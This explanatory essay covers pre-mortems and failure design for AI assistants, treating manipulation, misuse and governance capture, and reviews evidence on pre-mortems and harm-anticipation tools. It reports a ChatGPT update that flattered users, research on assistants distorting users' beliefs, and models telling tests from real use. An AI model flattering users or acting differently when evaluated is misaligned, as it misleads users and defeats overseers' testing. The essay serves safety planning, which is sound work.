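# Pre-mortems and failure design for AI systems: anticipating manipulation, misuse and governance capture

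## Designing for failure before it happens

Designing for failure means assuming that a system has already gone wrong, working out how, and building the system and its oversight with that failure in mind. Designers of nuclear power stations and chemical plants work this way because waiting to learn from a meltdown would be too dangerous. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. Their main products are general-purpose models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text, produce computer code or operate other software on request. The leading systems have at least 700 million weekly users (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), so a fault in one product can reach many people within days.

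Three failures are especially hard to catch by ordinary means: an AI system can manipulate its users, people can misuse it against others, and those who should oversee the system can come to serve the company they oversee.

### After the accident, or before it

In medicine, a post-mortem establishes why a patient died, and engineers and managers use the word for an inquiry after an accident or a failed project. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, proposed holding a similar inquiry before a plan is carried out. In a pre-mortem, the leader tells the team that its plan has failed, and the members explain why, rather than discussing what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary planning meeting. Explaining a future event as if it had already happened is called prospective hindsight. Klein uses this approach partly because people with doubts about a plan often keep quiet, and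 they can speak more freely once the leader has said that it failed.

A team running a pre-mortem can imagine the wrong failure, whereas a post-mortem starts from one that happened. Designers therefore need to know when waiting for evidence is good enough. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, sorted hazards by the size and frequency of the accidents they cause. Managers can use statistics to control small, frequent accidents at work. Air crashes, ferry disasters and hotel fires are rarer and worse, and analysis of past accidents guides the next round of precautions. Because even one reactor meltdown or runaway chemical reaction is unacceptable, designers have to find the defences against them by predictive analysis.

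AI fits this scheme awkwardly. Rasmussen's predictive strategy assumes a well-defined hazard in a tightly coupled plant, where the engineer knows that the core may melt and can trace how that would happen. An assistant that answers any question from anybody has no single hazard of that kind, and Rasmussen considered predicting risk in loosely structured work an unsolved research problem. The case for pre-mortems in AI therefore rests on the danger of waiting rather than on precise forecasts. That danger is high when harm is irreversible, spreads fast or stays invisible.

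Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the clearest example of irreversibility. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model the developer hosts. If the model turns out to help with something dangerous, a post-mortem can improve only later models.

OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents how fast one failure spread and was reversed. An update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the merits. The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and had reached all of them by Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about another 24 hours. The recovery was quick, but 500 million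 people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Harm that goes unreported may never prompt a post-mortem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user's regret at having followed the advice. They treat the resulting figures as a likely lower bound. Someone who regrets acting on a chatbot's advice may not return to say so, and someone who never notices the distortion cannot report it.

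There is a serious objection to acting early. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed. A pre-mortem does not resolve this dilemma, but it takes only a meeting and binds nobody to a rule. The decision that commits substantial resources comes later, when somebody chooses which imagined failures deserve a safeguard.

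### Who acts on whom

Manipulation is influence that changes what people believe or do by bypassing their judgement or exploiting a weakness. An AI system can manipulate its users even if its developer does not intend it to. Giving someone good reasons to change their mind is not manipulation, even if it works every time.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to harm others. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish misuse from accidents by intent. A criminal who uses a model to automate fraudulent emails is misusing it, whereas harm that a user causes unintentionally is an accident.

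Governance capture occurs when oversight shifts towards the interests of those being overseen. It is usually called regulatory capture when the overseer is a public regulator, but an internal safety team or a paid auditor can be captured in the same way. Capture does not require bribery. Rasmussen traced disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl to whole organisations drifting gradually towards danger under pressure to save money, and a review team under the same pressure could well drift too.

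A hypothetical product makes the differences easier to see. It is a chat assistant with ten million weekly users, a long-term memory of what each user has told it, and tools to send email and run code. Every figure about it is made up.

In this example, the assistant manipulates one user by telling him night after night that he is right in a quarrel with his brother. Its training favoured replies that users enjoy, and its memory holds a year of his complaints. Another user misuses the assistant by having it write and send a thousand emails that pose as messages from the recipients' banks. The company's safety reviewers, whose bonuses depend on launching on time, approve the email tool based on tests that the product team chose for them. This is governance capture, and it makes manipulation and misuse more likely.

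### Why ordinary tests miss them

Tests before release don't reliably reveal even simple faults. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world performance the "evaluation gap", and they report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Manipulation, misuse and governance capture add a further difficulty, because the usual measures of success can still look good when they occur.

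Satisfaction scores can reward manipulation. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was also circular, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the test counted the same kind of rating as evidence of quality.

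Experiments suggest that this problem was not limited to one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. It also left them more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the conflict. Participants stated these intentions just after a single conversation, so the lasting effect could be smaller, or larger with repetition. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real users' ratings, with conversations that had a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions receiving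 more approval than the baseline.

Severe failures can also be too rare for testers to find reliably. In the same study, 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance because the assistant confirmed a delusion. If each user of the example assistant has five conversations a week, about 38,000 of the 50 million weekly conversations would fall into this severe class. Yet a tester who reads 1,000 conversations drawn at random has a 47% chance of finding none (0.99924^1,000). The rate comes from one company's product in one week of December 2025 and measures potential rather than confirmed harm, so 38,000 is a rough order of magnitude. The tester would still face this problem if the true number were several times smaller.

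When people misuse a product, it works as its designers intended. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the example of TikTok, which sometimes removes a post automatically once enough users have reported it. Organised groups reported posts by influencers from minorities until TikTok removed the posts. The system would have passed a test of whether it removes heavily reported posts. Developers face the same difficulty with phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or data. As Hoffmann notes, a model lacks the context to recognise malicious intent, so a guardrail against phishing will probably block some honest emails too.

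Finally, a captured overseer reports that all is well, as does a good overseer of a safe product. Rasmussen, who treats safety as a control problem, writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". Here the overseer is the measuring channel, and an example shows how much capture weakens it. Suppose one in five new features of the example assistant has a serious fault. An independent reviewer finds four faults in five and raises no false alarms, so after her clean report the chance of a hidden fault drops from 20% to about 5% (0.04 ÷ 0.84). A captured reviewer reports only one fault in ten, so after his clean report the chance is still about 18% (0.18 ÷ 0.98). The two reports look identical, and telling them apart takes information that no test of the product can provide, such as who pays the reviewer and who chose the tests.

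### The three failures among other AI harms

Hoffmann's broader study draws on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive of more than 1,200 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from a close study of over 200 cases, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Only the first three mechanisms in the table involve an intention to harm.

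| Mechanism | What happens | An incident in Hoffmann's study |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions | Criminals used ChatGPT to write malicious software |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker makes the system misbehave or leak data | Investigators got ChatGPT to reveal personal details from its training data |
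| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions or produces biased output | An Arkansas programme wrongly calculated home-care hours for disabled people |
| Failure of human oversight | The person supervising the system does not correct it | Software flagged 97% of recorded English tests as suspicious, and reviewers still declared more than half of those invalid |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended in a setting where that does damage | Starbucks' scheduling software left staff with unpredictable hours and pay |

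AI failures were the largest group, with 89 of the 200 incidents. Misuse has its own row, but its true share is uncertain because in 48 incidents Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one. Outsiders could not see which model was involved.

Manipulation fits in several rows. A developer who sets out to exploit lonely users commits harm by design. OpenAI's flattering update looks more like an AI failure. The example assistant, which prolongs a family quarrel by pleasing its user as intended, comes closest to integration harm. Much manipulation may not be covered. Hoffmann leaves out the effects of AI companions on human relationships because such harms rarely occur as a single incident. The database also depends on what journalists choose to cover. A low count of manipulation cases there would therefore be weak evidence that manipulation is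 rare.

The table has no row for governance capture. CSET counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage. Capture affects the people who should have noticed the problem, so its link to the damage is indirect. The similar-sounding "failure of human oversight" concerns operators. The reviewers of the English tests, for example, probably suffered from automation bias, the tendency to take a machine's output as more objective than it is. A captured overseer may see the fault and have reasons to let it pass.

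### From an imagined failure to a restart

A pre-mortem by itself only produces a list of possible failures. To make a system safer, a team also has to rank those failures, build safeguards, set tripwires, escalate warnings, stop the system when necessary and restart it under conditions agreed beforehand.

The makers of the example assistant might imagine that, six months after launch, fraudsters have used its email tool to steal from thousands of people. This is a failure mode, a specific way the system or its oversight can go wrong. A hazard analysis is a systematic search for failure modes and their causes and effects. The team would then rank the failure modes by, for example, how likely each is, how much damage it would do and how long it would go unnoticed.

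The team can decide where to place safeguards by following the stages through which the harm unfolds. Bernardi and colleagues identify five: developers create a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. In the fraud case, the company could cap the number of emails a new account may send, which makes the capability harder to use for fraud. Mail providers could warn recipients, which makes the first harm less likely, and banks could delay unusual transfers, which limits the damage. Each measure is a safeguard layer, meant to stop what the others miss. Layers protect less than their number suggests if a single fault can defeat several at once, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, one spending cut could remove both the staff who maintain the email cap and the staff who read complaints.

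Next the team sets a tripwire, an observable condition that requires someone to act, such as fifty complaints about fake bank emails in a day. An escalation path specifies who must be told, how soon, and who has the authority to switch the tool off. A shutdown path specifies how to switch it off, including how to handle emails already in the queue and programs the assistant has started elsewhere. The plan should also state the conditions for a restart, because people who are losing money by the hour are in a poor position to decide them.

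In April 2025, OpenAI had prepared some of these steps better than others. It was able to withdraw the update within about a day, but the earliest warning, its testers' unease, led to no action because problems with a model's personality were not grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI later committed to treating them as grounds, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good.

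## How a pre-mortem is run and what the experiments show

A pre-mortem needs a plan, a leader, some paper and about half a day. Klein described the procedure in two magazine pages, and its users have since added detail. The most thorough instructions are in EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017). EFCOG is a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy. The report draws on almost eight years of pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site.

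### The procedure, step by step

The project manager first briefs the team, so that everybody criticises the same plan. EFCOG recommends that the briefing cover both construction and early operation, because designers can still remove a weakness that would cripple the finished system. It also recommends holding the session early, since people who have spent a year on a design take criticism of it personally.

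The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. A polite request for comments tends to produce much less than this announcement does, as Klein showed in a class at a 2022 conference. He gave attendees time to read the workshop's agenda and asked for questions or comments about the plan, but nobody spoke. McDermott (2023), an attendee, had noticed some oddities in the order of events but didn't mention them. After an announced failure, a doubt like hers answers the leader's question. The announcement may also change what people look for. According to a training sheet called *pre mortem*, Klein holds that people who worry about a plan still assume it will work, and that this assumption narrows their thinking without their noticing.

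Next, everyone works alone and in silence, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. Klein allows a few minutes, and EFCOG allows up to 20. Under EFCOG's method, the session leader moves on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing.

Participants write down their reasons before discussing them because ideas get lost in conversation. Only one person can speak at a time, so the others have to wait, which psychologists call production blocking. People also hold back for fear of being judged. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) cites both effects as weaknesses of free-form brainstorming. EFCOG adds that the most vocal members steer everyone else's thinking, or start solving a problem before the team has finished looking for others. Writing first lets a junior engineer record that "the reviewers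 were too close to the product team" before the head of product speaks. Writing in silence also keeps the lists independent, so the same reason appearing on four of six lists is better evidence than four people nodding after the first person has spoken.

Team members then take turns reading one reason aloud from their lists until none are left. Klein has the project manager go first, presumably because others find it easier to criticise a plan after its owner has done so. The limit of one reason per turn matters because someone who read out a whole list could leave the next person with nothing new to add, and EFCOG wants each member to own part of the result.

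In one of Klein's cases, this step brought out a problem and its solution, neither of which had come up in a long kickoff meeting. A team was making algorithms available to military planners. In the pre-mortem, a member who had sat silently through the kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on certain laptops used in the field. It turned out that the algorithm's developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

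Finally, someone has to change the plan. In Klein's version, the project manager reviews the list after the session and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. This leaves the decision with the person who is probably most committed to it. EFCOG has the whole team write a response under each risk, and members can then vote for the risks that worry them most, using, say, three stickers each.

### Longer lists and better lists

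Klein's article rests on a single experiment from 1989, in which Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain an event. People who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. Klein wrote that prospective hindsight improves the ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30%, but *The premortem*, a critical chapter on the method's evidence, points out that the experiment never assessed the quality of the reasons. The stronger claim has still spread. EFCOG cites Klein's article for an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

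A team that lists thirteen reasons for failure instead of ten is no safer if the extra three are trivial.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) tested the quality of the risks that teams identified. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. All the teams received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had relied on a contact fuse, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method had produced them. A "quality" risk had to score above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had foreseen the rare and damaging problems that the original planners had missed.

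*The premortem* reports that the pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks, recommended better changes and caught more of the problems from the historical case. This is the best evidence that the method improves the content of a list, but it comes from one scenario and only about 17 to 25 teams, judging by team size. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, summarises the same results more modestly, claiming superiority over brainstorming in three of its hypothesis tests.

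Brainstorming may also be a weak method to compare against. In a master's thesis, *Improving Planning*, Peabody (2017) compared the pre-mortem with a method that asks people to imagine the worst case. When 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced statistically similar numbers of solutions and reasons the plan might fail. In a later experiment, 82 participants evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so a team with enough time might benefit from using both.

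EFCOG's own figures come from 39 pre-mortems on real projects at Savannah River, where teams identified 1,232 risks, or about 32 per session, ranging from 11 to 60. Projects carried 425 risks into their formal registers, of which 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortems and the rest from later reviews of each part of the project. These numbers show that the method is quick and misses some risks, but not that it beats an alternative, since there was no comparison group and the pre-mortem came first, when the obvious risks were still there to find. The report also does not count how many of the 313 risks came true, or how many real problems never reached a register.

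### Lower confidence

The most consistent finding is that pre-mortems reduce people's confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for the H1N1 influenza virus under one of five conditions. According to *The premortem*, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. The researchers attributed this to students treating the failure as certain and looking only for reasons for it.

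Imagining the future is apparently not enough to produce this effect. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a plan for dealing with a possible security breach at their university. Some imagined that it had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only those who imagined failure differed from the control group, and their confidence dropped more. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no difference between people who did the pre-mortem alone and those who did it in groups. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference, so the result is weak support for replacing the meeting with a form that people complete alone.

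Lowering a team's confidence is an improvement only if the team was overconfident, and the effect can be short-lived. After the students in the H1N1 study proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. Their added confidence may have been reasonable because they had improved the plan, or writing down solutions may have reassured them whether or not the solutions were any good. The experiment could not separate these explanations because nobody carried out the plan.

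### Changes to plans, and to results

There is little evidence that pre-mortems reduce failures. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members in total who held pre-mortems early in a year-long project. On average, a team found 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Excessive complexity, such as too many levels, was among the main reasons. Most teams had identified solutions, but surprisingly few revised their plans to make the game simpler.

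Peabody's first experiment comes closest to measuring results. Fifty-two Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, half with a pre-mortem and half with a standard military method of evaluating plans. With the pre-mortem, teams committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the task. This is encouraging, but the cadets got feedback within minutes and carried out their own plans. An AI company may wait months to learn of a harm, and the people who plan the product, train the model and answer complaints often work in different departments.

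### Blaming outside causes

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, in *Problems with Premortems*, found a side effect of pre-mortems that is important for a company examining its own product. Across three preregistered studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some imagined that they had done badly and explained why. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine a result.

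The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining a good result. It also led people to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather, more than their own skill or effort. It did not affect whether they tried to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction. This may be because people who blame outside causes see little they can change, but the studies do not establish that link.

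Luck decides many basketball games, so some of the blame was probably accurate. The participants were individuals recruited online, explaining their own performance. A team might correct the bias, because an engineer can point out what the marketing department got wrong. It might equally make the bias worse if everyone in the room works for the same company and prefers an explanation that spares them all. In one of Klein's examples, from a session at a large company, one executive blamed the imagined failure on the chief executive's retirement and another blamed a government agency's change of policy, both plausible reasons that don't require anyone in the room to have made a mistake.

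An AI developer can easily blame outside causes for all three failures. It can say that users wanted flattery, criminals sent the emails, and the regulator was short of staff. Each explanation may be true and still leave out the company's decisions. Users did like OpenAI's flattering update, but OpenAI chose to train on their ratings and to release the update despite testers' unease.

A leader can counter this bias by asking, whenever someone reads out an outside cause, which of the company's decisions allowed it to do damage. The leader writes the answer beside the cause. Beside "Criminals opened thousands of accounts", for example, the leader might write "we let a new account send email on its first day". This technique is inferred from Gandhi and colleagues' result and would need its own experiment.

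### Three failure statements for an AI assistant

Klein's leader announces one failure, but an AI product needs a separate announcement for each kind. If the leader says only that the assistant has "caused serious harm", most people will probably write about criminals, who are easier to imagine than a slow change in users' beliefs and more comfortable to discuss than a colleague's bonus. Each statement should describe the harm and leave the cause open, or the team will explain only the cause it has been given. For the example assistant, the leader could read out these three:

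- "It is a year after launch. Thousands of our users have cut off a parent, a partner or a close friend after months of talking to the assistant about them. Many now say they regret it. Our satisfaction scores rose every month."
- "It is a year after launch. A criminal group has used our assistant to take the savings of four thousand people. Every account it used had passed our checks."
- "It is a year after launch. An outside inquiry has found that our safety reviewers approved two features that they privately thought were dangerous. Nobody was bribed and nobody broke a rule."

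The details about scores, checks and rules are meant to prevent easy answers by showing the team that the usual signs of success were present, as they may well be in a real case.

For the second statement, one member should play the adversary and write as the criminal would, starting from what he wants and which of the assistant's tools would get it with the least effort. The third needs a different role, such as a launch manager who must have the reviewers' approval by Friday and has only legitimate means of persuasion. The role for the first is less obvious because the harm can happen without anyone intending it. A member could play the training process and ask which reply would earn the highest rating in each situation.

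Outsiders help because they don't share the team's assumptions. EFCOG recommends "wild card" members, people with broad experience and no direct connection to the project. For the assistant, these might include a bank's fraud investigator and a family counsellor. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) warns of "faux gatekeepers", people who claim to speak for a community, or who once did but have since lost touch with it. An outsider who depends on the company for regular work may be as reluctant as an employee to write down the third kind of reason.

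The results need protection too. An Atlantic Council article on defence planning, co-written by someone who led an outside review team that used pre-mortems, lists inappropriate use of the results within government as a possible pitfall. In a company, a manager could hold a candid answer against the person who gave it. Collecting unsigned sheets for the third statement would reduce that danger, but it would mean giving up Klein's round of reading aloud.

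The game developers' experience suggests that listing reasons for failure changes little unless someone is obliged to act on them. Before the meeting ends, the team should therefore give each reason it accepts a tripwire and an owner, a named person responsible for dealing with it. The entries below, including their thresholds, are invented.

| Failure | Accepted reason | Owner | Tripwire |
|---|---|---|---|
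| Manipulation | Training rewarded replies that users rated highly, and memory brought old grievances back into new conversations | Head of model training | In a monthly sample of 1,000 conversations about family quarrels, the assistant sides with the user in more than 700 |
| Misuse | A new account could send hundreds of emails on its first day | Head of the email tool | Ten accounts less than a week old each send more than 200 emails in one day |
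| Governance capture | Reviewers' bonuses depended on launch dates, and the product team chose the tests | Chair of the board's audit committee | Reviewers approve 15 features in a row without asking for a change |

The owner in the last row is outside both the review team and the product's chain of command, because neither can credibly watch for its own capture. A team cannot work through every reason for failure this way. At EFCOG's average of 32 risks per session, writing three statements for each would produce nearly a hundred, and the sticker vote provides only a rough first selection.

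### Pre-mortems written by AI

Language models can list dozens of reasons for a failure in seconds, and there is some evidence that imagining failure also improves their own plans. In *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark that tests models' plans in a simulated world, all six models had fewer failures when they simulated what could go wrong before acting. For the strongest, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, immediate failures fell by 73–80% and latent ones by 69–72%. Asking the same models to criticise and refine their own plans cut total failures by only a little over 40%. In two mid-tier models, imagining failure reduced latent failures by 26%.

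A company's plan differs from a plan in a simulator because much of the relevant knowledge is in people's heads. Giving a model the project's documents would not have revealed the shortcut that Klein's algorithm developers were keeping to themselves. Klein also believes the session makes a team quicker to notice early signs of trouble, and a list that arrives by email would probably help less with that.

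The case for machine lists is stronger when they are used as material for a human session. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that people and models, separately and together, write stories about how advanced AI could fail, partly because people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. In *Adaptive Planning*, Veinott and Lehman (2024) compared students' and GPT-4's evaluations of the same plan as a first step towards finding out whether a model's reasons differ from people's, in which case a team would gain from having both.

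Govers and colleagues tested AI assistance in live team sessions, but the teams brainstormed possible impacts rather than assuming a failure and explaining it, as in a pre-mortem. Fifty-four people took part in ten workshops, some with an AI tool and some without. For a chatbot companion that offers emotional support, the teams with AI produced 48% more ideas. Much of the increase was in benefits, with 68 listed by teams with AI and 29 by teams without, compared with 96 and 80 risks. For a medical system that allocates kidneys, the teams with AI listed 46 risks and the others 42. The risks that people thought of were more systemic and longer-term than the tool's, which mostly concerned the model's capabilities. A team that relied on such a tool might therefore miss risks such as manipulation over months or the capture of reviewers.

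The tool also made participants more comfortable with the chatbot, although a pre-mortem is supposed to unsettle people who are too comfortable with a plan. On a five-point scale, comfort with using the chatbot or recommending it to someone close to them averaged 2.74 with AI help and 1.97 without. The teams with AI had listed more benefits and more mitigations, which may explain the difference.

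Participants preferred to come up with their own ideas before using the tool, and one reported that her team became less critical of its output when time was short. Both observations support having people write down and read out their own reasons before the leader introduces the tool's list, with enough time left to question it.

A model can also be asked to explain the opposite failure. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a forecasting pre-mortem in which a model is prompted to suppose first that the consensus estimate was much too high and then that it was much too low. For the example assistant, the equivalent would be a fourth statement that a team focused on criminals is unlikely to think of, in which the company guarded so heavily against fraud that it blocked thousands of honest users from sending urgent emails.

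## Finding the failures a team would not think of

A pre-mortem brings out failures that people already know about or suspect, so it cannot reveal one that nobody in the room has thought of, however freely they speak.

In 1962 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two ways forecasts go wrong. A failure of nerve keeps people from accepting that something entirely new is possible, while a failure of imagination leaves them with too simple a picture of the future. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) argue that AI developers rarely lack nerve, since they are used to treating almost any problem as one that AI could solve. They suspect that a lack of imagination is often why developers fail to anticipate harm.

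Boyarskaya and colleagues read the statements in 35 papers from NeurIPS, a large AI research conference that in 2020 began asking researchers to describe possible misuse of their work and what would happen if it failed. Some researchers took "harm" to mean war or mass disaster, or damage to the company deploying the system. Some placed the responsibility on later engineers or malicious users, and some theorists suggested that their work was too abstract to need the exercise. The review quotes examples without counting them, so it doesn't show how common each attitude was. Researchers who want a paper accepted may also describe fewer problems than they can imagine.

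The people most often missing from such statements neither build nor use the system. Boyarskaya and colleagues mention academics whom students rate on a website and musicians whose income depends on what a streaming service recommends. For the example assistant, that person is the brother in the family quarrel, who may never have used it. A general checklist may not help a team think of him, and it can narrow the search to the harms its writers had in mind. Researchers have therefore built tools that start from the specific product.

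### Past incidents matched to a new design

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests a tool of the same name that developers use while writing a prompt, the instructions that turn a general model into a product. Changes are still easy to make at that stage. The tool takes only the prompt as input, converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compares it with the embeddings of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database. A symbol beside the prompt becomes more alarming as more reports resemble the prompt, and clicking on the symbol shows the headlines.

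This measures resemblance to past problems, which is only a proxy for risk. A prompt that posed a new kind of danger would resemble nothing in the archive, so the symbol would probably not show a warning.

Farsight also has a language model suggest uses of the product, including high-stakes uses and misuses, with a possible harm for each. Developers can open a tree that branches from the product to its uses, from each use to the people affected, and from each person to possible harms. They can add, edit or delete branches and rate the severity of each harm. For the example assistant, one path might run from "advice about family quarrels" to "the relative who isn't in the conversation" to "loses contact with a brother or sister".

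Wang and colleagues tested the tool on 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts, half of them software engineers. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes alone listing harms that an email summariser might cause. They then had up to 25 minutes to consider a toxic-text detector using one of three aids, each used by 14 people: the full Farsight, Farsight Lite (which lacked the tree), or a document combining Microsoft's guide to harm modelling with a published list of harm types. Finally, they worked alone again, on an article summariser.

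In this last task, people who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms than in the first. Farsight Lite users listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the document listed 0.14 fewer. The tree therefore did not visibly increase the number of harms listed, although its users were more likely to consider people affected indirectly and harms that lead to further harms. The last task came soon after the training, so the study does not establish whether the habit lasts.

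Seven reviewers then rated the likelihood and severity of all 989 harms without knowing which aid had produced them. Farsight raised the number of harms that people envisioned but did not significantly change their average likelihood or severity. If the extra harms had been trivial, the averages should have fallen, so the longer lists probably contained a larger number of serious harms.

However, the reviewers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings that noisy could easily hide a real change in either direction. An average also can't show whether a list now includes a disastrous failure that nobody had considered, and finding such a failure is the main reason to use a tool like this.

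Farsight's users liked its news reports less than its other features, partly because the reports often had little to do with their prompt. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool meant to find past incidents that better match a user's product. The user enters the product's name, description, technology and purpose. GPT-4o then classifies the product by eight features, such as its field of application, its users and the kind of output it produces. The tool scores each past incident by adding a learned weight for every feature it shares with the product, plus a weighted measure of how similar the two descriptions are. The user gets the five highest-scoring incidents, each with a story of how something similar could happen with the new product, ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggested precautions.

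For a service that sends marketing emails, much like the example assistant's email tool, RiskLens picked a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters. A simpler method, which compared only the descriptions, picked an incident in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

Across 50 products, GPT-4o, acting as judge, picked the RiskLens incident over the simpler method's choice in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86%. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens, so the test partly measures how well RiskLens learned to match GPT-4o's judgments. Tang and colleagues checked 50 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This makes the result more credible, though a check by people outside the project would have been stronger.

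The user study involved 21 people familiar with AI, including graduate students and researchers. Each drew a diagram of how they would assess the risks of a chosen product, explored the incidents that RiskLens recommended, and then revised the diagram if they wished. They rated their revised plans higher than their first ones on all 11 measures, including completeness, rigour and confidence. One said of the first attempt, "my judgment was just like a gut feeling", and found that the incidents gave reasons for it. The study had no comparison group, and nobody independent rated the plans. People would probably think better of a plan after spending another hour on it, with or without RiskLens. Greater confidence in a risk assessment could also do harm if it leads a team to stop looking for more risks.

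The participants raised useful objections. They wanted to know which vulnerable groups an incident had affected, which country's law applied and which safeguards were already in place. One pointed out that a privacy incident may not apply to a company that already has its users' informed consent. Tang and colleagues added 13 features based on such comments and retrained the system. It then won 91% of its comparisons, up from 86%, but the rise is hard to interpret because the judge was also applying new criteria drawn from the same comments.

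Teams can also draw general warning signs from past cases. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examines 774 AI applications, 261 of them harmful, and presents seven charts on which a team can place an idea before building it. The charts help a team compare how well a model must perform to be useful and safe with how well it can realistically perform. For example, moderate accuracy is enough for transcribing voicemail but not for transcribing a court case. The method deliberately leaves out misuse, and it would probably miss an assistant that flatters its users, because flattery can do damage even when the model performs as well as it needs to.

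### Generated uses, people and harms

Because incident archives record little slow manipulation or governance capture, a team also needs possibilities that nobody has reported yet.

Tang and colleagues describe two other tools that don't start from a past case. AHA! takes a scenario for deploying an AI system and generates examples of harm to each group of people involved. ExploreGen takes an AI technology, generates possible uses for it, and sorts them by the risk categories of the European Union's AI Act. AHA! is therefore more useful to a team that knows what it is building and wants to know who could be hurt, while ExploreGen suits a team that doesn't yet know how people will use its technology. However, the Act's categories are a rough guide to harms that lawmakers did not have in mind.

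Starting from uses makes sense, because participants in the Farsight study most often said that imagining uses was the hardest part. One participant realised they had been thinking only of the United States, and had never considered that a government might use the product to monitor people's phones.

Generated suggestions seem most valuable when people build on them. Farsight generated the suggestions that online moderators might use a toxic-text detector to find abuse and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. One participant combined these and added that moderators could receive death threats from the groups they had censored. A team also has to decide for itself which suggestions describe harms, since other participants disagreed about some of them, such as students feeling left behind because they don't use a mathematics app.

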